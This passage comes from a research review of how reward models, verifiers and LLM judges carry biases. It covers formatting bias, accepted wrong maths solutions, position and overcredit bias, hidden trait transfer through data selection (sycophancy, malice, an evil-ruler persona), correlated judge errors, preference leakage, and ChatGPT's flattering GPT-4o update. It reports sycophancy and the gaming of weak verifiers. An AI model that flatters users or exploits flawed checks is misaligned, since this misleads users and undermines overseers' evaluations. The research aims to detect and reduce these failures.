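| PPO, planted bias | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Another group's iterative DPO, no planted bias | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Another group's PPO, no planted bias | 7.9% | 57.4% |

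Offline and iterative DPO used the same amount of prompt data, so the difference between them comes from letting the policy write new answers after each update. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after 60,000.

Other researchers had trained the policies in the last two rows from the same starting model, using reward models fitted to larger collections of ordinary preference data. One of these policies used bold text more than any policy with the planted bias. Ordinary data can therefore produce the same result, and the planted pairs need not account for all of the increase in the other rows. A separate offline DPO experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct included the necessary control, a reward model without planted pairs. This model also increased both formats, but the biased ones increased their target formats further.

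During iterative DPO, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as its judge and adjusts for length, rose from 10 to 33 percent. A developer watching that benchmark alone might have seen only improvement, but the policy's accuracy on a set of difficult maths problems barely changed, from 30.0 to 30.7 percent. Some of the higher win rate may reflect better answers, but some may reflect bold text, which the length adjustment doesn't correct for. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 89.5 percent of the researchers' edited pairs.

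The later counterfactual tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues show that newer reward models still favour lists or bold text.

### Accepted solutions that are wrong

Rao and colleagues, whose proof about false positives appeared earlier, also had people check solutions that a verifier had accepted. A mathematician can check whether a solution is sound, while people can disagree about whether a list improves an answer.

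Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each maths problem. The verifier was a simple rule that compared the final answer with a reference answer. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected solution. Three people with mathematics PhDs graded 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from. Two judge models graded 1,000 from each group. The table shows the share of accepted solutions that each grader considered wrong.

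| Attempts needed | Mathematicians | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The rates are high partly because the graders also considered the reasoning. In one example, a different model had to find the reciprocal (about 2.414) of the decimal part of √2. It calculated 2.42, produced strings of unrelated words, and then gave 2.414 as its final answer. The verifier accepted this because it checked only the last line. Such a solution is harmless if developers want only correct final answers, but if they train a model on it, they also train it on the nonsense.

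With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28 and 35 percent could be chance, but the difference between 28 and 49 percent is unlikely to be. Only one mathematician graded each solution, so we don't know how often two mathematicians would have disagreed.

Both judges also marked more solutions wrong in the harder groups, so a developer could use them to notice the trend. But their rejection rates were only about a quarter to a half of the mathematicians'. A developer who relied on the larger judge would believe that about one in eight solutions in the hardest group was wrong, when the mathematicians rejected almost half.

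Rao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Sampling two solutions per problem gave 5,246 pairs, and training on them raised the model's average score on five maths benchmarks from 17.9 to 21.7. Sampling sixteen gave 16,241 pairs but raised the score only to 20.7. The one-point difference is larger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3 points), although there were only three runs of each. False positives could explain it, but so could the difficulty of the extra pairs, which come from problems that the model rarely solves and require larger changes to the policy.

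### Choosing by position

Some verifiers choose an answer partly by its position in a list. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measured this for multiple-choice questions about long videos. Given a video, Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight answers with reasoning to each question, and a second model then picked one using frames from the same video.

The weakest verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, showed the clearest bias. On 500 five-option questions, the first option was correct 20.2 percent of the time, but Phi-3.5-Vision picked it 8 percentage points more often than that when given 48 frames. It picked the last option 13.4 percent of the time, although that option was correct 23.4 percent of the time. The more capable verifiers picked the first option at a rate within 1.4 percentage points of how often it was correct.

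Phi-3.5-Vision's bias toward the first option was concentrated in replies that gave a bare letter instead of using the requested answer format. Across eight combinations of benchmark and number of frames, the bias was 7 to 32 points in these replies and not significant in replies that used the requested format.

On Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 questions with six options each, using Phi-3.5-Vision as the verifier was also less accurate than choosing a candidate at random. Its picks were correct 51.8 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent for a random candidate and 58.9 percent for the most common answer among the eight candidates. Position bias can't fully explain the low accuracy, because Phi-3.5-Vision's picks were less accurate than the majority vote even where it had no significant preference for the first option. The best verifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0 percent, but at least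 one of the eight candidates was correct 78.8 percent of the time, so even GPT-5.6 Sol missed many correct answers.

When Qwen3.5-27B picked among its own answers, its accuracy was almost the same as that of the majority vote. It did not favor the first option, and chose it slightly too rarely. On another benchmark, it picked its most common answer 95 percent of the time, so it did little more than count the answers, but used more compute.

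### Wrong steps that look right

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that many process verifiers give high scores to plausible wrong steps, which they call *overcredit bias*. These verifiers score each step of a solution in order to catch faulty reasoning that a check of the final answer misses. On a benchmark of labelled steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95 percent of correct steps but also 69 percent of wrong ones. Its acceptance of a step therefore multiplies the odds that the step is correct by only about 1.4.

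Suppose a verifier passes a solution only when it passes every step, and its mistakes are independent from step to step. A solution with ten correct steps then passes 62 percent of the time, and one with nine correct steps and one wrong step passes 45 percent of the time.

The researchers trace the bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset of labelled steps, 73 percent of the steps are correct but only 14 percent of the full solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution incorrect even if the others are right. A verifier trained mostly on correct steps tends to label new steps correct.

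Best-of-N uses only a verifier's ranking, so a generous verifier can still work well. The bias matters when wrong steps outrank correct ones, and measuring that requires looking at the outputs.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a new version of the verifier, called PRISM, to score a correct step above a wrong one in the same context. It accepted 47 percent of wrong steps, down from 69 percent, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from about 4 to 13 percent. Selecting with PRISM improved accuracy in best-of-N and in *guided beam search*, in which the verifier scores partial solutions and the generator continues only the best ones. A step that the verifier scores too highly can do more damage in guided search because the generator may build on it.

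The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, once with each verifier. The policy trained with PRISM solved 42.5 percent of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 31.2 percent for the one trained with the original verifier. It also did better on two other benchmarks and slightly worse on two, and neither policy solved any problems on a sixth. This comparison shows which verifier was better to train with, but not how much either one improved the policy. We also can't attribute the whole difference to fewer false positives, because PRISM's new training pairs and different loss may have improved its ranking in other ways.

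### Passing on a trait by choosing the data

All these biases concern features that a careful reader could find in the text. Selection can also pass on a trait that doesn't appear in any of the selected examples. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* with *logit-linear selection*, a method that only filters preference pairs, leaving the responses and the annotators' choices unchanged.

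It starts with a *teacher* model and a *trait prompt* such as "You really love owls." For each pair, the researchers measure how much more likely the teacher is to write the chosen response than the rejected one, first with the trait prompt and then without it. The pair's score is the difference between these two measurements. Write $x$ for the user's prompt, $y^+$ for the chosen response, $y^-$ for the rejected one, $s$ for the trait prompt and $p$ for the teacher's probabilities. Then

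$$w = \big[\log p(y^+ \mid x, s) - \log p(y^- \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose a pair concerns how to mend a bicycle tyre. The chosen response's log-probability is 2.0 higher than the rejected one's without the trait prompt, and 2.1 higher with the owl prompt. The pair's score is the difference, 0.1, although neither response mentions an owl. Later versions of the method also divide each score by the length of the responses. The researchers score the whole dataset, keep the highest-scoring pairs, and train a *student* model on them without the trait prompt. The share kept depends partly on the dataset. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) kept the top 5 percent of positively scored pairs from Stack Exchange, but all positively scored pairs from OpenAssistant.

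Students trained this way favoured a particular animal, replied in Spanish or took on the persona of an evil ruler, depending on the trait prompt. Syla and Li (2026) describe the controls in lecture notes on the work. The researchers removed examples directly related to the trait so the student couldn't copy them, and used only English data for the language experiments. They also tested the student without the trait prompt, so the behaviour had to come from the training. The effect also appeared in students whose architectures differed from the teacher's.

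The proposed explanation is that a language model's log-probabilities have a simple approximate structure,

$$\log p(y \mid x, s) \approx \langle \psi(x,y),\, \phi(s) \rangle,$$

where $\psi$ turns a prompt and response into a list of roughly 10,000 numbers, $\phi$ does the same for a system prompt, and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Adding a trait prompt then corresponds to moving in a certain direction, $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. Almost any pair of responses points slightly towards or away from that direction. Training on many pairs that point slightly towards it moves the student the same way, as if it had received the trait prompt. If different models share roughly the same $\psi$, this also explains why the effect carries over between them, though that is an assumption of the theory.

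This also explains why reading single examples doesn't reveal the trait. Suppose each selected pair pushes the student 0.05 units towards loving owls, and 1 unit either way along an unrelated direction, such as formality. In any single pair, the unrelated push is twenty times as large. Over 25,000 pairs, the pushes towards owls add up to 1,250 units, while the unrelated pushes, if their directions are random, mostly cancel and typically leave about 158. A person or judge model that reads a few dozen pairs will see ordinary advice about bicycle tyres, because the trait depends on a small tendency across the whole selection.

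Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated the experiment with more serious traits. They had a small model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, score 740,000 pairs from the Tulu 2.5 dataset against a prompt for sycophancy and another for malice towards humans. For each trait, they kept 25,000 pairs and trained five students on them, including models from the Llama and Qwen families. These students showed more of the target trait than untrained students and students trained on a random subset of the data. The random subset controls for the possibility that preference training on any data might change how sycophantic a model is.

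Hu and colleagues also showed that the trait can be detected from the dataset as a whole. They searched for the system prompt that best explained all the selected pairs. For the sycophancy data, one recovered prompt included "I will only compliment you", along with an odd warning about carbohydrates. For random subsets, the search almost always returned generic prompts.

Developers are unlikely to filter their data with an owl prompt by accident. But they do use judge models to decide which examples to keep, and a judge with a slight bias could conceivably make a similar selection. These experiments show that selection alone can pass on a trait, but not how often this happens with ordinary judges.

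### A trait nobody planted

OLMo 3 is a family of language models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the 7-billion-parameter model at each stage of training after pretraining. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then pushed back with replies such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32 percent of the time after it.

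The DPO data came mainly from two sources of about equal size. In one half, GPT-4.1, as the judge, picked winning and losing models from a pool of 23. In the other half, a fixed rule always preferred an answer from the large model Qwen3-32B to one from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the fixed-rule half alone raised the rate to 35 percent. The judged half alone produced less than half of the full increase. When the researchers swapped the winners and losers in the fixed-rule half, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

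The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give way under pressure. Blank and colleagues suggest that DPO teaches the student the differences between the two models, including those unrelated to why one answer is better. They trained 15 more students on answers from different pairs of models and found that the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate well.

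Differences in ability could also explain this result. Larger models in this test were generally more sycophantic, so a pair with a large gap in sycophancy usually has a large gap in ability too. Some of the challenges were direct orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", and a student that learns to follow instructions better might obey them more often. Reversing the labels doesn't separate the two explanations, because it reverses both differences.

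The preference pairs looked harmless. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not wrongly give way in any of them. The chosen responses agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that response was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time. A developer who checked this dataset for sycophancy would probably have concluded that training on it would reduce sycophancy. This differs from the process that Shapira and colleagues described, in which the preference data themselves reward agreement.

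Filtering didn't help much either. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a standard attribution method linked most strongly to the behaviour did not reduce it, and a random sample of about 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect. On the fixed-rule data, the 25,000 pairs that logit-linear selection scored as most sycophantic raised sycophancy by less than 3 points more than a random 25,000 did. The method did work on Tulu 2.5, as Hu and colleagues had found. If nearly every fixed-rule pair carries the same small signal, choosing between them makes little difference, and there is no small group of bad examples to remove.

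### From small models and planted biases to larger systems

Planting a bias or reversing the labels gives strong evidence of cause because the rest of the training stays the same. It gives much weaker evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere. Developers of commercial chatbots use many kinds of data and several scorers, so one bias may offset another. They may also train for much longer than the single passes and three rounds used here, which may make the effect larger, since formatting in Zhang and colleagues' experiments kept increasing as the policy wrote new answers.

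Most of the policies and students had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models, and biases can weaken or strengthen as models improve. The preference for the first option disappeared in more capable video verifiers, but the tendency to abandon a correct answer under pressure was generally stronger in larger models. Results from small models may therefore overstate some biases and understate others, and researchers need to repeat the experiments at larger scales to find out which.

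## Studies of shared errors: why verifiers are weak as independent judges

A developer who distrusts one scorer can add a second and keep only the outputs that both accept, or have a panel of models vote. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but if they make the same ones, the extra models use more compute and make the developer more confident without improving accuracy much.

### What a second opinion is worth

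Suppose each of two filters passes 10 percent of bad outputs. If their mistakes are independent, a given bad output gets past both filters only 1 percent of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, and each filter passes a share $p$ of bad outputs, then

$$P(\text{both pass}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $\rho = 0.4$ this comes to 0.01 + 0.036, or 4.6 percent. If the two filters' errors were independent, the second would catch 90 percent of the bad outputs that got past the first, but at this correlation it catches only 54 percent.

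A shared bias can cause two filters to make correlated errors. If both overrate confident wording, confidently worded mistakes will tend to pass both. The second filter leaves fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are confidently worded than before.

Voting has the same weakness. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, shows that if voters are each right more often than not and err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. Nine independent judges who each answer 68 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly reach 87 percent by majority vote. If the nine always agree, the majority is right only 68 percent of the time.

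The *effective number of judges* shows where a real panel falls between these extremes. Take $k$ votes that each have variance $v$, and let every pair have correlation $\rho$. Their average has variance $v\,(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$, while the average of $n$ independent votes has variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.4, two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes and nine are equivalent to 2.1. Adding more judges can never raise this above 2.5, because the formula approaches $1/\rho$ as the panel grows.

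### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 1,000 questions from MNLI, a language-inference dataset in which each question asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label.

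The judges were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the questions. Across all 36 pairs of judges, the average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18 \text{ votes}.$$

To measure how much shared errors reduce accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel with the same error rates as the real one, but whose members erred independently on questions of similar difficulty. The simulated panel's majority vote was right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the real panel.

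Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, which has the same format as MNLI; on AlphaNLI, where the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains what happened; and on RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two responses.

| Questions | Effective votes | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Same judges if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
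| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, and by a margin small enough to be chance.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions, and they were right on 90.9 percent of those. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on more than 99.9 percent.

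More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the MNLI result from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, lowered it to 70.7 percent. Across the four sets of questions, neither method closed more than 11 percent of the shortfall. A third method, which accounts for overlap in the judges' errors, closed 21 percent on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. When all nine judges choose the same wrong label, no reweighting can recover the right one.

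Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels and the sampling temperature barely changed the correlation. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 percent.

### Shared mistakes or ambiguous questions

People also disagree about many of these questions. Given "A man is holding a guitar on a stage", for example, reasonable readers could say that "The man is a musician" follows or that the sentence leaves it open. Kohli chose a third of the questions from those on which the human labels were most divided.

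All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI questions, 36 of which came from the third where people disagreed most. On average, 35 percent of people had given the panel's "wrong" answer. Some of the shared errors are therefore defensible minority readings, and the 22-point shortfall probably overstates how much worse the panel is at the task.

Ambiguity does not explain everything. On the 179 questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Human annotators aren't fully independent either. Kohli roughly estimates that ten of them are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, still about twice as many as the nine models.

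Judges could also fail together without any shared bias, simply because some questions are hard for all of them. To account for this, the simulation grouped questions by how much people disagreed on them, but difficulty measured this way explained only 7 percent of the shortfall. A question that people find easy may still be hard for every language model, so Kohli's results are better evidence that the judges fail together than of why they do.

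Questions with an answer key give cleaner evidence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. (Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than the random baseline.)

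Models that shared a company or a base architecture agreed more on their errors, which fits the evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on almost every question that both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection between the models. A panel of newer and better models may therefore be less independent than a panel of older ones.

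### Grading models that share the judge's mistakes

Correlated errors also distort a single judge's grades. Kim and colleagues used each judge's answers as the answer key and graded the other models against it. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. The overestimates were often largest for models from the judge's own company.

Suppose a judge answers 80 percent of questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 percent correctly. Both are right on 55 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 15 percent. The judge marks the model's answer as correct when it matches its own. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions they both miss, the judge wrongly accepts another 9 percent of the model's answers and gives it a grade of 64 percent. If they gave the same wrong answer on only a third of those questions,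 as expected by chance, the grade would be 60 percent, the model's true accuracy.

The same judge now grades a model that is right on 90 percent of the questions. The judge and the model are both right on 78 percent and both wrong on 8 percent. If they again give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong, the model's grade is about 83 percent. The real gap between the two models is 30 points, but the gap between their grades is only 19.

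Judges often read a proposed solution and decide whether it is right, rather than working from their own answer, so they may notice something they would have missed alone. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of checking in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine benchmarks that ranged from Sudoku to graduate-level science.

They measured how useful a verifier is by its *verifier gain*:

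$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}.$$

The solver here is the generator. Accuracy under repeated sampling levels off at the verifier's precision, so the gain is the most that extra sampling can add. Across 144 pairings of solver and verifier, the gain predicted the actual improvement better when the system allowed ten attempts than three.

A verifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to its gain. Suppose a solver is right 90 percent of the time. A verifier that accepts every answer is 90 percent accurate but has zero gain. A verifier that accepts 85 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones is only 85.5 percent accurate, but it raises the accuracy of accepted answers to 98.7 percent, a gain of 8.7 points.

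Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers, larger gains when they checked other models in their family, and the largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, even when the two came from different families. The study measured this resemblance with a separate model that compares the meaning of texts.

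These results suggest a bias towards familiar reasoning, but other factors could partly explain them. A strong model's own answers leave less room for improvement than the answers it checks from weaker models in other families. Strong models also tend to check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73 percent of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a model has already corrected every mistake it can recognise, it will find few more by checking again.

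Checking helped most in maths and logic puzzles, some of which, like Sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. It helped less with factual recall, because a verifier that hasn't learned a fact usually can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one.

### Judges and their students

A generator can come to resemble its judge through training. Developers often have a strong model write training data for a smaller one, then use the same strong model to grade the smaller model's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges tend to favour models trained on data the judges wrote. The paper's title is their name for this effect.

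GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a smaller model was then trained on each set of responses. The three large models judged the trained copies against one another on two chatbot benchmarks.

The *preference leakage score* measures how much higher each student's win rate is under its own teacher than its average under both teachers, relative to that average. If a student wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other teacher does, its average is 50 percent, and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20 percent.

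The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 percent with Mistral-7B students and 27.9 percent with the larger Qwen-2.5-14B students. It was also high for Llama and Gemini but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage doesn't affect every pair of judges.

The effect weakened as the judge and the teacher became less closely related. The table gives the scores for Mistral students in the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison.

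| Relation between the student's teacher and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

The score also fell to 5.2 percent when the large models only chose between pairs of responses for preference training and did not write the training text. Mixing in other data reduced the effect in proportion, but Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared.

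Much of the effect seems to come from style. When the researchers had another model rewrite the students' responses to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. When they neutralised the formatting instead, it fell to 9.8 percent. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' responses when asked, but a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written a response was right 82 percent of the time. A judge can therefore favour its students' responses without being able to say which ones are theirs.

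The leakage score shows that two judges disagree in a way that favours their own students, but not which judge is wrong. Gemini's student might be better on the qualities Gemini scores highly. Li and colleagues therefore also used pairs that people had judged, in which one response came from a model trained on GPT outputs. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model's response 17.8 points more often than it wrongly preferred the other. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but a warning in the prompt did not help.

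### Looking for a judge that errs differently

The results of Lu and colleagues support choosing a verifier from a different model family than the generator. This should work better than self-checking, but it doesn't make the verifier independent. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was only 0.047 higher within families than between them, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

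Another reply is that panels still beat the average judge. Verga and colleagues had earlier reported that a panel of smaller models outperformed one large judge. Kohli argues that there is no conflict, because they compared the panel with the average judge, not the best. In Kohli's data, the nine judges averaged 67.5 percent on MNLI and the panel scored 72.0 percent. Identifying the best judge takes human labels, so a developer without any may reasonably prefer the panel.

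A panel can beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check claims about 12,726 products, such as whether a laptop stand is silver. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. It still agreed with the final labels 95.0 percent of the time, and no single judge did better. Three judges from different model families agreed with the labels 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three prompts.

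The 95.0 percent figure is biased in the panel's favour, because Scarinci and colleagues sent a product to an expert only when the panel disagreed with its original label. They accepted the other 89 percent of labels without review, but had an expert audit 400 of them. The expert overturned 12, none of them among the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed.

Those 100 unanimous verdicts look much more reliable than the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's test. The audit covered only cases where the panel also agreed with the original label, and that agreement is further evidence that the verdict is right. The questions were also easier to settle because the judges had the product description. Even with no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

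*Decision models* are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. Because their design is so different from that of language-model judges, their opinions might seem more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with inexpensive language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All of them applied the same grading criteria to essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already graded.

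The researchers took the decision models' most confident errors on seven sets of graded texts, 12 from each set, and checked how the three language models had judged the same items. The language models repeated 96.0 percent of Jev's errors and 86.5 percent of the Decider's. If the errors were independent, these rates would have been about 50 and 48 percent, based on how often each judge gave that wrong grade to other texts with the same criterion and human grade. More expensive language models also repeated most of these errors.

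This undermines a popular way to save money, in which a cheap model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive judge. Such a system can be much cheaper, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. But even with the best possible confidence threshold, it never beat the best single judge by more than 3.7 points, and most gains were far smaller. The cheap model's confident errors never reach the second judge, which would usually have made the same errors.

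Some of these errors may be mistakes in the human grades. Checking where a model most confidently disagrees with a dataset is a good way to find mislabelled items, and the human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 Jev errors that had several raters. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, every model that applied those criteria literally would differ from the human grades in the same way. The Decider's developers used some training labels from a model closely related to the OpenAI judge, which could explain some of the Decider's overlap with the language models. Jev's training data are not public.

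### Giving the judges a source to check against

Adding judges may help less than giving them more information. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested three small language models on factual claims, half of which the researchers had made false by changing a number or a name. When the models had nothing to consult, a majority of them accepted 43 percent of the claims with false numbers and 12 percent of those with false names. Their wrong acceptances had correlations of 0.40 and 0.37, close to the value in the two-filter example.

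All three judges accepted the same false number about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the same false name about 18 times as often. Zhou and Lin calculated these ratios only from claims that GPT-4o could recognise as false, so the claims were possible to judge.

A common safeguard is to check a case further when the judges disagree, but this can't catch a false claim that all of them accept. After such a check, 20 percent of the false numbers still went undetected.

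JuryProbe instead starts with a labelled sample and measures how often the judges wrongly accept the same claims. If the overlap is high enough, the same judges recheck every claim the panel accepts, this time with a trusted reference text. In the tests with numbers and names, this reduced false acceptances to zero. The judges could detect the errors once they had the relevant facts, and adding more judges that lacked the same facts would not have supplied them.

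The procedure never reconsiders a claim that the panel rejected, so the system still accepted only 58 percent of the true claims in the number test and 64 percent in the name test. Giving the judges a reference for every claim raised both rates to 100 percent with no false acceptances, but required two to three times as many checks against a reference.

These results also depended on ideal references, which directly contradicted the false claims. When the researchers instead used a simple keyword search to find evidence on scientific claims, false acceptances fell from 21 percent to about 2 percent, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60 percent to around 30. On claims that contradicted themselves, references made the judges worse, raising the share they accepted from 1 percent to 14 percent. Zhou and Lin note that checking a claim against a source doesn't necessarily reveal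 a fault in the claim's own logic.

### How many human labels a judge can save

People can also correct for a judge's errors directly. A developer who wants to know how often a new model is right could have a judge grade 100,000 answers and people grade 1,000 of the same kind. On the smaller set, the judge's average grade minus the human average estimates the judge's bias, which the developer can subtract from the judge's average on the larger set. The corrected average is an unbiased estimate even if nobody knows what causes the judge's bias.

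Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels this can save. Let $\rho$ now be the correlation, over the new model's answers, between the true grade (right or wrong) and the judge's grade. Even with unlimited free judge grades, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number. If the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the new model is right, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and the human labels are worth at most twice their number. A developer who would have needed 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

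The saving is often smaller. Suppose the new model is right 90 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 94.4 percent of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The judge's grades are then correct 90 percent of the time, but $\rho^2$ is only about 0.2, so the developer still needs about 800 of the 1,000 labels. A judge that accepts every answer would also be correct 90 percent of the time, but it would save no labels.

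In experiments with models from 2024, the best possible factor stayed below two in nearly every case, including some in which the judge was stronger than the model it graded. The clear exceptions were leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty, rather than only mark answers right or wrong, helped somewhat and pushed the factor slightly above two for one other model.

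The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as in the Sudoku example. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit for the standard correction method rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades. The theorem also concerns measuring a model's average performance, not filtering its outputs, where even an imperfect verifier can remove many mistakes. But it does apply to evaluations of new models that may be better than any available judge, where human labels are hardest to replace.

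## Reports from deployed systems: flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, and several used biases the researchers had planted. Evidence from commercial chatbots is scarcer because outsiders can't inspect the reward signals. OpenAI has published accounts of how it traced two of ChatGPT's habits, flattering users and mentioning goblins, to the rewards used in training.

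### Rewarding the thumbs-up

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost at once that the updated model flattered them. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

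OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

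The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing signals score a flattering answer 0.3 points below an equally good plain one, and that three changes each add 0.15 points to flattery. If 10 percent of the starting model's answers are flattering and $\beta = 0.1$, training without the changes lowers that share to 0.6 percent. A developer who tested each change separately would see a share of only 2.4 percent each time. With two changes the share is 10 percent, and with all three it is 33 percent.

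### Good results and an uneasy team

OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the candidate versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

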